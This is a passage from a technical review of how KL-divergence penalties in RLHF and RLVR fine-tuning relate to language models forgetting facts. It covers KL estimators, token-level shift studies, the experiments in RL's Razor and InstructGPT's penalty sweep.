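A fact can also be easy to lose because the reference model rarely produces it. Suppose the model answers an obscure question correctly 1% of the time. The table compares the KL divergence caused by losing or gaining such an answer with that caused by losing a well-known one. In each case, the remaining answers keep their relative odds.

| Change in the answer's probability | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
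|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.1 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.9 to 0 | 2.30 | infinite |
| 0.01 to 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.01 to 0 | 0.010 | infinite |
| 0.000001 to 0.01 | 0.082 | 0.010 |

Reverse KL averages the log-probability ratio over the policy's own answers, so an answer the policy never gives adds nothing to the average. The policy can therefore stop giving an answer that had 1% probability under the reference model with a KL of only 0.01 nats. For an answer that had 90% probability, the KL need not exceed 2.30 nats. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, points out more generally that a small KL does not limit every probability ratio.

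A language model's probabilities rarely reach exactly zero, so forward KL is seldom infinite in practice. When the answer's probability falls from 1% to one in a million, forward KL is only 0.082 nats. This is eight times the reverse KL, but at β = 0.1 the penalty is still less than 0.01. Training methods based on forward KL therefore protect unlikely answers somewhat more than reverse KL does, but much less than an infinite penalty would.

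Reverse KL also penalizes learning an unlikely answer more than forgetting one. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% adds 0.082 nats to the KL, while lowering it from 1% to one in a million adds 0.010. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the penalty makes it impossible to add a response to which the reference model gives zero probability.

### Which tokens change in real models

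The arithmetic shows how much a rare fact could change when average KL is small, but training may not change facts that much. Token-by-token comparisons of models give some idea of where the changes occur. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) generated answers to 1,000 prompts with fine-tuned chat models, always choosing the most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token.

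On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of these tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. For three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues call these tokens "shifted". Common examples were "However", "cannot" and "Here", mostly words of style, structure or refusal. Differences were largest near the start of an answer. In one answer, the breed name "Chihuahua" and most details of the dog's weight and length were also the base model's top-ranked tokens.

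They concluded that the knowledge in the answers comes mainly from the base model. That is plausible, but their evidence for factual tokens is limited to examples and lists of frequently shifted words. They did not label factual tokens and count how many had shifted. Their method also gives the base model the chat model's words as context, so once a claim appears in an answer, the tokens that follow from it can look unshifted even if the claim is false.

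One of the paper's examples shows how much can depend on an early word. Asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model fine-tuned with SFT, answered, "No, Facebook did not change its name." The base model, prompted with three example answers to other questions, correctly gave the new name as Meta. After "No", the rest of the false sentence is predictable, so few tokens could count as shifted under the measure even though the answer is entirely wrong.

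Training that deliberately changes a model's knowledge can also shift only a small share of tokens. *ADEPT* (2025) applied the same measure to models given further pretraining on medical text. Ordinary further pretraining shifted 5.61% of tokens, about the same share as in the chat models. The ADEPT method shifted 2.18%, mostly medical terms. We therefore can't tell from the share of shifted tokens alone whether training changed a model's style or its knowledge.

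### Sparse changes under RLVR

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied RLVR more finely, by comparing models' predictions token by token. The researchers started with two models trained on maths from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba. SimpleRL was trained with GRPO, and DAPO with a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. Both wrote solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the researchers compared their predictions at every token with the base model's.

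They used Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages each distribution's KL divergence from the midpoint of the two. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. JS divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026), using the rank-based measure, also reports far fewer shifted tokens after GRPO than after SFT.

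Most predictions stayed the same under DAPO, which has no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot be the only reason for this. SimpleRL, which has the penalty, changed fewer predictions, but the two runs also differed in other ways. In a more controlled comparison, Meng and colleagues trained a smaller model twice with DAPO and varied only the clipping limit, which restricts how much an update can raise a token's probability. The tighter limit left more positions unchanged, with no KL penalty in either run.

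Even when only a few tokens change substantially, those changes can include facts. If a date's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and a wrong date takes its place, the JS divergence at that one token is 0.37, well above the 0.1 that Meng and colleagues used as the threshold for a large change. In a 500-token response, 2% of positions is ten tokens, enough for several dates or names.

To test how much these few changes matter, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between models. One model generated the solution, and a second supplied the next token wherever their predictions differed by more than a set threshold. The researchers gradually allowed more swaps. The table gives the number needed to bring AIME 2024 accuracy roughly to the second model's level, not counting swaps where both models produced the same token.

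| Model writing the solution | Model supplying the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

So a few dozen tokens can account for the whole difference in accuracy between two models that agree on almost every other token. The swapped-in base tokens mostly looked reasonable, but each one changed the text the model had to continue. Something similar could happen with facts, where a single name or date decides whether an answer is right, although these experiments measured mathematical reasoning.

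Meng and colleagues did not single out factual tokens either. Their word clouds show that large changes often fell on function words, reasoning terms and parts of equations, while numerals and operators mostly stayed the same. Numerals in a maths solution usually come from the problem or a calculation, so their stability is weak evidence about remembered dates. The word itself was also a poor guide to where large changes occurred. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at positions with large changes, yet the prediction had barely moved in most places where it appeared.

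They also found that DAPO changed some predictions the base model had been confident about, so confidence does not fully protect a well-known fact. When a prediction changed a lot, the trained model's new top choice was usually one the base model already found plausible. It was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. This is only weakly reassuring, because the base model's second choice for a date is often the most likely wrong one.

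The preference for plausible tokens also depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) used 30 hard maths prompts to test a form of RLVR designed to encourage exploration. Among positions with large changes, tokens with a base probability below 0.001 became the most likely choice more than ten times as often with this method as with the other methods tested.

### How trainers estimate the penalty

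The log-ratio is only one of several ways to estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. For a token that the policy has just sampled, let ρ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Three estimators are common:

$$k_1=-\ln\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\ln\rho$$

In the earlier question about Australia's capital, the probability of Canberra fell from 0.9 to 0.5, and the true reverse KL was 0.511 nats.

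| Estimator | If the policy says Canberra | If the policy says Sydney | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 |
| k₂ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 |
| k₃ | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 |

Both k₁ and k₃ give the correct KL on average. People training models often prefer k₃ because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples. But training follows the estimator's gradient, which can be wrong even when the estimator is correct on average.

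The gradient also depends on whether the KL estimate is in the reward or the loss. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, subtracts k₁ from the reward and treats k₁ as a fixed number. GRPO adds k₃ to the loss and differentiates it. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes every version as a coefficient c times the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability. The penalty makes that token less likely when c is positive and more likely when c is negative.

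For true reverse KL, c is ln(π/π_ref). Subtracting k₁ from the reward gives this coefficient, and so does putting k₂ in the loss, even though k₂ is a biased estimate of the divergence. Putting k₁ in the loss gives c = 1 for every token. The reference model then has no effect on the penalty's gradient, which averages to zero because probabilities add up to 1. Whatever the value of β, the penalty only adds noise and does not keep the model close to the reference.

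With k₃ in the loss, c is 1 − π_ref/π. This is close to the correct coefficient only when the two probabilities are similar.

| Policy probability ÷ reference probability | Correct coefficient | Coefficient with k₃ in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −9 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −999 |

### What the wrong gradient does to facts

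Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that putting k₃ in the loss gives, on average, the gradient of forward KL at each token. This confirms what GX-Chen and colleagues suspected about GRPO. If every answer is a single token with its own adjustable score, then by Amos's formulas the average gradient for each score is π − π_ref with k₃ in the loss and π(ln(π/π_ref) − KL) with reverse KL.

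In the earlier DPO example, the probability of a new wrong date rose from 0.001 to 0.541, at a total divergence of 3.16 nats. Reverse KL would push that date's score down with a strength of 1.69, compared with 0.54 for k₃ in the loss, so k₃ does less to remove a false answer that training has introduced.

When training has almost eliminated a true answer, however, k₃ in the loss is in principle better than reverse KL at bringing it back. Suppose the true answer's probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.001 and a single wrong answer has taken its place. Reverse KL pushes the true answer's score up with a strength of only 0.009, while k₃ in the loss, though biased, averages 0.90, a hundred times as much. But almost all of that average comes from the rare samples, one in a thousand, where the policy still gives the true answer and the coefficient is −899. Liu and colleagues warn that such large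 coefficients can destabilise training.

Using k₃ in the loss does not protect facts the way forward KL over whole responses does. It compares the policy and the reference model only after text that the policy has written, so it does not protect a fact at the end of a sentence that the policy no longer starts.

Reusing samples adds another error. Many trainers save time by making several updates from one batch, so later updates use responses from a slightly older policy. To correct for this, they can weight each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. PPO applies this weighting to the whole reward, including the penalty. Liu and colleagues found that code with the penalty in the loss usually omits the weighting.

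Experiments suggest that *What Broke & Why* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that the KL term "barely regularizes" because nearly every GRPO implementation still puts k₃ in the loss. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with β = 0.5 and found that k₃ in the loss did restrain the policy, though k₂ kept it closer to the reference model. Only k₁ in the loss was almost indistinguishable from having no penalty. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), a study of models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, k₁ in the loss let the policy drift until the estimated divergence fell below zero, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. In the same study, k₃ caused gradient spikes and k₂ was stable.

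Newer code can avoid the bias while keeping k₃'s accuracy as an estimate. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an option in the training library verl that reports k₃ but uses the gradient of k₂. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies k₃ by a ratio that always equals 1 but whose gradient supplies the missing part. Rounding can still distort the penalty when the two models are nearly identical, as they are at the start of training. Amos shows this in standard 32-bit arithmetic and proposes more accurate formulas, but does not measure the effect on training.

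Shah and colleagues compared the versions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems. Subtracting k₃ from the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every β they tried. Using k₁ in the reward and using k₃ in the loss were the two dependable choices. They tested the trained models on MMLU's college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which require some factual knowledge as well as reasoning. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average score was 19% higher in relative terms with k₁ in the reward than with k₃ in the loss. For Llama, the advantage was under 4%.

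They also measured forward KL from the reference model on the biology questions during Qwen's training. It stayed lower when the loss included k₃, even though that version scored worse.

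## Does measured KL divergence predict how much a model forgets?

A small average KL guarantees almost nothing about rare facts, but it might still predict how much a model forgets in practice. The strongest evidence that it does comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal), which argues that models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning than with SFT because reinforcement learning changes their outputs less.

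### The experiments in *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO, varying the learning rate and other settings. They measured forgetting as the drop in average score on six unrelated benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, IFEval (following instructions), HumanEval (coding), and HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense). They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

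When SFT and GRPO models did equally well on the new task, the GRPO models' scores on other tasks were almost unchanged, while the SFT models' scores fell. The gap was widest in maths, where even small gains from SFT came with large losses on other tasks.

Finding the cause required far more runs than were practical with language models, so the researchers built a toy problem called ParityMNIST. A small network first learned to classify 500 pictures of clothing and 500 handwritten digits. For a digit, any answer with the same parity counted as correct, so the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 for a picture of a 4. The researchers then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

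When plotted against the KL divergence on digits, that loss followed the same curve for the SFT and reinforcement learning runs. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, meaning KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, R² was 0.71. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less accurately in the toy problem, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

The KL measured here is forward KL, unlike in the usual penalty, although reverse KL predicted forgetting nearly as well in the toy problem (0.93). The language-model and robot runs also had no KL penalty, so something else kept the GRPO models' divergence low. The researchers measured KL only on prompts from the new task.

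### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Many policies can solve the new task perfectly, and some are much closer to the starting model than others. Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. A policy that gives each even digit 0.2 is always right, with a reverse KL of ln(0.2/0.18), or 0.105 nats. A policy that always answers 0 is also always right, but its reverse KL is 1.71 nats. (Forward KL is infinite for both, because neither ever gives an odd digit.)

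Shenfeld and colleagues tested their explanation on a toy problem. They calculated which perfectly accurate output distribution was closest to the starting network's, then trained a network with SFT on labels drawn from it. This "oracle" SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. In this problem, at least, forgetting depended more on the distribution the network learned than on the training algorithm.

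Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution near the starting model because it is on-policy: it trains on the model's own current answers. If correct answers earn 1 and all others 0, each step raises the probability of each correct answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, this training converges to the perfectly accurate policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting model. The optimum under a KL penalty approaches the same policy as the penalty's weight, β, goes to zero. Neural networks don't generally meet the conditions, and real training can end far from this limit. GX-Chen and colleagues' language models, for example, settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers.

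The chemistry experiments also tested whether learning from wrong answers could explain the difference between GRPO and SFT. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. An offline method that trained on both right and wrong answers from other sources behaved like SFT. So the benefit seems to come from training on the model's own answers.

### Old prompts and new prompts

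On old prompts, a link between forward KL and forgetting is close to a matter of definition. Let p_old and p_new be a model's probabilities for the answers to an old question before and after further training. If p_old matches the true frequency of each answer, the average rise in the prediction loss is

$$\sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y)\ln\frac{1}{p_{\text{new}}(y)}-\sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y)\ln\frac{1}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}})$$

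*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives this identity for a task the model has fully learned. *RL's Razor* makes the surprising claim that KL on *new* prompts can stand in for KL on old ones, but acknowledges that it cannot yet explain why a larger shift on the new task disrupts earlier knowledge.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the substitution works only when the new and old prompts are similar enough. This is a serious restriction for factual knowledge because maths solutions, for example, contain few names and dates.

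### Weaker correlations elsewhere

In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), MMLU questions or Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, then tested them on the other tasks and on maths and safety. But across their runs, the correlation between forward KL on the new task and forgetting was only 0.52, so a linear fit would account for 27% of the variation in forgetting.

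The table gives their results for two small models. "Self-SFT" trains on the starting model's own correct answers, while "SFT" uses answers from a larger model. Each cell shows the KL divergence, then the average number of points lost on other tasks.

| Model and training task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
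| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO has the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row, but of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL caused less forgetting in four of the six rows. KL predicts forgetting even less well across tasks. GRPO on Countdown gave Llama a larger KL than SFT on IFEval did (70.6 against 61.1), yet Llama lost nothing on other tasks after GRPO and 26.2 points after SFT. KL therefore separates GRPO from SFT well, but a given KL doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of forgetting.

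Two studies from 2026 found even less regularity. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught models new information from news-style or biomedical documents, then correlated each model's KL on the training text with its declines in instruction following and maths. The eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, and three were negative. Each used only six models, so a correlation needed to exceed about 0.81 to reach conventional statistical significance. The results therefore don't confirm the link, but they are only weak evidence against it.

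Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to match a frozen copy of the same model that saw extra help, such as a worked solution. The rank correlation between reverse KL and the change in scores on earlier tasks was −0.19 when KL was measured per token and −0.48 when it was measured per response. Negative values mean that more KL went with more forgetting. The two measures ranked the models differently. One version had a KL of 4.10 nats per token but gave five-token answers, for a total of 20.6 nats per response. Another had 0.09 nats per token but averaged 553 tokens per response, for a total of 40.4 nats. Average scores on earlier tasks never changed by more than 3 points, so there was little forgetting for KL to predict.

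The later theory in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes a link between KL divergence and forgetting only for policies that do equally well on the new task. This excludes some of the comparisons where the link fails, but not the contradictions between the two kinds of SFT on old abilities.

### Other explanations for the smaller loss

Chen and colleagues use a simulation to explain the advantage of on-policy data. They represent a model's behaviour as a probability curve with two humps, a large one for old knowledge and a small one for the new task, and train the model to move the small hump to a new position. SFT resembles minimising KL from the target to the policy, which forces the policy to cover everything in the new data. In the simulation, SFT stretched the small hump and then drew probability away from the large one. Reinforcement learning moved the small hump and left the large one almost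 intact. When the curve started with only one hump, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. It also caused forgetting when the target was far enough away.

Experiments on real models supported this. The models forgot little during SFT if the current model generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. Because GRPO's scores are relative, it makes no reward-driven update when all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward. Rewards therefore don't change the model on questions it has mastered or on those far beyond it, whereas SFT keeps training it toward the supplied answer. Chen and colleagues tested a related idea with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without relative scoring. It learned less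 than GRPO but usually forgot about as little, so relative scoring is probably not essential to limiting forgetting.

Learning rates complicate both explanations. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated the training of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the case in which SFT forgot most in Chen and colleagues' study. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost essentially nothing on other tasks. In a tool-use experiment, using a lower learning rate and batch size lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but raised the score on old tasks by 9.27 points. Chen and colleagues had reported that SFT could not reach the same accuracy with a lower learning rate, so the outcome depends on the settings tried.

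Some of the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning may therefore reflect how aggressively researchers trained with each method. Lai and colleagues, for instance, used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT. This weakens the claim that on-policy data causes the difference more than it weakens the claim that KL predicts forgetting, since gentler training probably lowers KL too.

### From a predictor to a penalty

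A correlation between KL and forgetting doesn't show that penalising KL will prevent forgetting. A high learning rate, for example, can increase both. A penalty may then reduce the divergence on training prompts while the large updates still disturb answers to other questions. The oracle experiment is better causal evidence than the correlation, but it changed a toy network's training labels rather than adding a penalty.

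In direct comparisons, the KL penalty has shown small or inconsistent benefits. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.05 and of zero. The two settings produced similar gains and similar forgetting, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained without the penalty already forgot very little, so there was little forgetting for it to prevent.

Luo and colleagues created more room for improvement by training vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence. In this setting, GRPO did cause forgetting. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, fell from 51.2% to 39.7%. This model's final accuracy across the five tasks was 52.2% with the KL penalty and 48.5% without it. But the penalty did not help consistently across the three model sizes, and it consistently reduced how much the models learned.

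Lai and colleagues trained models on seven image-and-text tasks in sequence, with β = 0.01 in the runs that used a KL penalty. They then tested each model's general abilities, with and without written reasoning, on MMMU (college subjects with images), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and POPE (identifying whether an object appears in a picture).

| Test | Before training | SFT | GRPO with penalty | GRPO without penalty |
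|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, reasoning | 52.1% | 40.1% | 54.2% | 52.2% |
| MMMU, direct answer | 48.7% | 39.9% | 51.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 47.5% | 30.6% | 48.3% | 45.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, direct answer | 40.0% | 30.1% | 42.2% | 42.3% |
| POPE, reasoning | 86.6% | 81.4% | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| POPE, direct answer | 82.2% | 81.5% | 84.0% | 87.6% |

Removing the penalty did not change the MMLU-Pro score when the model answered directly, but lowered it by 3 points when the model reasoned first. On POPE, the score fell 14 points with reasoning and rose almost 4 points without it. Both formats used the same weights, so removing the penalty seems to have damaged the model's reasoning more than the information it could draw on. POPE also measures false statements about a picture the model is shown, rather than misremembered facts. The run without the penalty was unstable, and the researchers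 restarted it several times from earlier checkpoints, which may partly explain its scores.

The table compares scores on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, after models learned from 5,000 invented news passages in the document-training experiment by Padmanabhan and colleagues. The last column shows fine-tuning without a penalty, at the learning rate that taught the most new information while limiting losses in instruction following, maths and coding to about 5 points each.

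| Model | Before | Fine-tuning | With KL penalty (β = 0.1) | Learning rate chosen to limit forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.9% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.7% | 34.6% | 33.9% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 32.8% | 35.2% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7% | 26.9% | 27.9% | 34.5% |

In the three models that showed a loss, the penalty recovered almost none of it. Changing the learning rate recovered nearly all of it, and three of the four models also learned more of the new information this way than with the penalty. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the penalty, because the researchers didn't tune the learning rate for the penalised runs in the same way. On the biomedical documents, models trained with the penalty scored between 4.8 points lower and 4.6 points higher on MMLU-Pro than they did with ordinary fine-tuning.

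Kaplan and colleagues got a much better result from a KL penalty, which reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2. Their training data included other known facts of the same kind, so the penalty covered the behaviour they wanted to protect. A penalty computed only on news passages or maths problems does not cover that behaviour. Sweeping β under reinforcement learning and measuring factual accuracy tests the usual penalty more directly.

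### What the knowledge tests show

Average forgetting can rise without much loss of knowledge. *RL's Razor* reports only the average over its six benchmarks, so MMLU and TruthfulQA may have moved much less than coding or instruction following. In Davion and Rui's experiment, instruction following (IFEval) fell by up to 8.3 points and coding (HumanEval) by up to 6.1, but MMLU never changed by more than 0.21 points, even though KL per token varied about 200-fold.

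Padmanabhan and colleagues found a pattern that may explain this. Later fine-tuning tended to do the most damage to the abilities that post-training had improved most. The correlation was at least 0.83 in three of their four models and 0.56 in the fourth. Instruction following, maths and coding got worse, while scores on knowledge tests usually changed less, although Qwen3-8B lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, could not show much loss of knowledge because their models scored between 25% and 32% on it, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

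Multiple-choice accuracy can also stay the same while a model gets worse at recalling a fact unaided. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) points out that accuracy among a fixed set of answers does not change if all of them lose probability in the same proportion. Suppose a model gives the right date of a treaty with probability 0.60 and three listed wrong dates with probability 0.10 each. After training, these probabilities fall to 0.06 and 0.01, and an unlisted wrong date takes most of the rest. The model still picks the right option on a test like MMLU, but it will usually give a wrong date when asked without options.

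Average accuracy can hide lost facts even when the test format is suitable. If a model forgets 80 answers out of 1,000 and learns 80 others, its accuracy stays the same. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and Bethge (2025) therefore count questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right, and correct for guessing. They found low to moderate forgetting in base models after SFT or reinforcement learning, alongside moderate to large gains in maths and logic. Those gains would offset the losses in an ordinary average.

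Besides benchmark scores, Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs internally. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities between paragraphs, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against the starting model and the SFT model scored 0.56, so SFT had clearly reorganised the network more. But a model could keep the same pattern of similarities and still get a date in one of the paragraphs wrong. None of these studies of KL and forgetting tested obscure facts separately, as PopQA does, so we can learn little from their correlations about the facts that an average KL protects least.

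## What happens to factual accuracy when the KL penalty is made stronger or weaker?

Training the same model with different values of β, the weight on the KL penalty, tests the penalty's effect directly. In the best-known experiment of this kind, from the InstructGPT project in 2022, raising β to a hundred times its usual value did not undo the benchmark losses that RLHF had caused. However, those benchmarks tested reading comprehension. In later experiments that tested facts, the choice of reward greatly changed how often models stated falsehoods, even with a KL penalty in place.

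### The InstructGPT sweep

Ouyang and colleagues normally used β = 0.02. When scores on several public benchmarks fell after RLHF, they tried to fix this by raising β to values as high as 2.0 in their smallest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Scores on DROP and SQuAD, the two benchmarks they tracked, never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts dropped sharply, as one would expect from such a tight constraint.

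The choice of reference model doesn't explain the failure. A penalty toward an SFT model cannot restore what SFT has damaged, but the reference in this sweep was GPT-3 before any fine-tuning. Using the fine-tuned starting model as the reference instead gave similar results.

Mixing in pretraining text worked better. This method, called PPO-ptx, adds a term to the objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\ln\pi(x)\big]$$

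Here x is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data and γ is the term's weight. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining passages for every response sampled during reinforcement learning. With γ at 20 or more, the 1.3-billion-parameter model regained the performance it had lost on both benchmarks, and the reward fell only slightly.

PPO-ptx also imposes a KL constraint, because maximising the average log-probability of pretraining text is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from that text's distribution to the policy. The two quantities differ only in sign and by a constant. The experiment therefore compares two constraints, reverse KL on customers' prompts and forward KL on pretraining text. In a sample of the customers' prompts, 46% were requests to write something, and under 3% were questions about a supplied passage. Even at β = 2.0, the penalty may have kept the model close to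 GPT-3 on requests for stories while letting it change more on reading questions.

DROP and SQuAD consist of questions about a supplied passage. In one DROP item, the passage gives the age breakdown of a city's population, and the model must name the second-largest group. SQuAD includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to which the model should reply "Not in background". The sweep shows that a strong penalty can fail to protect an ability, but it provides little evidence about factual recall, because a model could do well on either test without remembering any facts about the world.

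The table gives scores for the smallest and largest models. "PPO" means RLHF with the usual KL penalty and no pretraining text. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 100.

| Test | 1.3B: GPT-3 | 1.3B: PPO | 1.3B: PPO-ptx | 175B: GPT-3 | 175B: PPO | 175B: PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 58.9 | 48.1 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 25.4 | 21.6 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
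| TruthfulQA, truthful | 31.2% | 54.6% | 29.7% | 28.4% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 19.3% | 52.4% | 28.5% | 25.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

In the small model, much of the loss may have come from SFT. The 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model scored 46.6 on SQuAD, slightly below the PPO model. However, PPO started from a more lightly trained SFT model, with two passes over the data instead of 16 and some pretraining text mixed in. In the large model, SFT lowered the SQuAD score only to 65.9, so reinforcement learning probably caused more of the loss.

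### Truthfulness rose as reading fell

The same PPO runs that lowered reading scores greatly raised TruthfulQA scores. Almost all the truthful answers were also informative, so the gain didn't come simply from evasion. But when the large PPO model was prompted to answer "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 87.9% of its answers were truthful and only 38.2% were both truthful and informative.

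Adding pretraining text reduced this gain in truthfulness and, in the small model, eliminated it, although more of that model's truthful answers were informative than GPT-3's. This is probably because the pretraining text contains the myths in TruthfulQA's questions, so a method that keeps the model good at predicting that text may also preserve the myths.

InstructGPT's lower hallucination rate was also measured on tasks such as summarisation, where the model works from a supplied text, and TruthfulQA mostly covers common myths. None of these measures shows whether the model retained little-known facts, such as the date of an obscure treaty.

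Ouyang and colleagues also asked people to rate the overall quality of responses from models trained with different values of β, this time with pretraining text mixed in. Ratings were best at β between about 0.01 and 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.0, so a moderate penalty still helped. But benchmark scores did not depend on β alone. When they trained the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model for twice as long, its DROP and SQuAD scores fell from above GPT-3's level to slightly below it.

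### Smaller losses elsewhere

Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives a more favourable account of the penalty. The Qwen team used PPO with β = 0.04 and found that, with their reward model, this was enough to counteract the alignment tax on tests of common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension. It was not enough for code and maths, and the team also mixed in pretraining updates. They found that these updates did little if their weight was too small and interfered with learning from the reward if it was too large.

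This contradicts InstructGPT on reading comprehension, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. The report includes no scores with and without the penalty, and it explicitly limits the claim to one reward model. The two values of β aren't comparable either, because the same β constrains the model less when the rewards are on a larger scale.

Some RLHF runs had little or no alignment tax. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Anthropic's 2022 study found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard benchmarks but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on nearly all of them, without any pretraining updates. Size alone can't explain this, since InstructGPT's largest model lost 18 points on SQuAD. A stable benchmark score under a KL penalty therefore isn't evidence that the penalty protected it, because the score might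 have been stable without the penalty.

When forgetting occurs, a stronger penalty tends to reduce it but also limits new learning. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared PPO runs with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values partly reduced forgetting, but averaging the weights of the models before and after RLHF gave a much better trade-off. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* found a similar trade-off with its own modified penalty. Qwen3-1.7B retained less of its maths ability when β was small, and had more trouble learning to chat when β was large.

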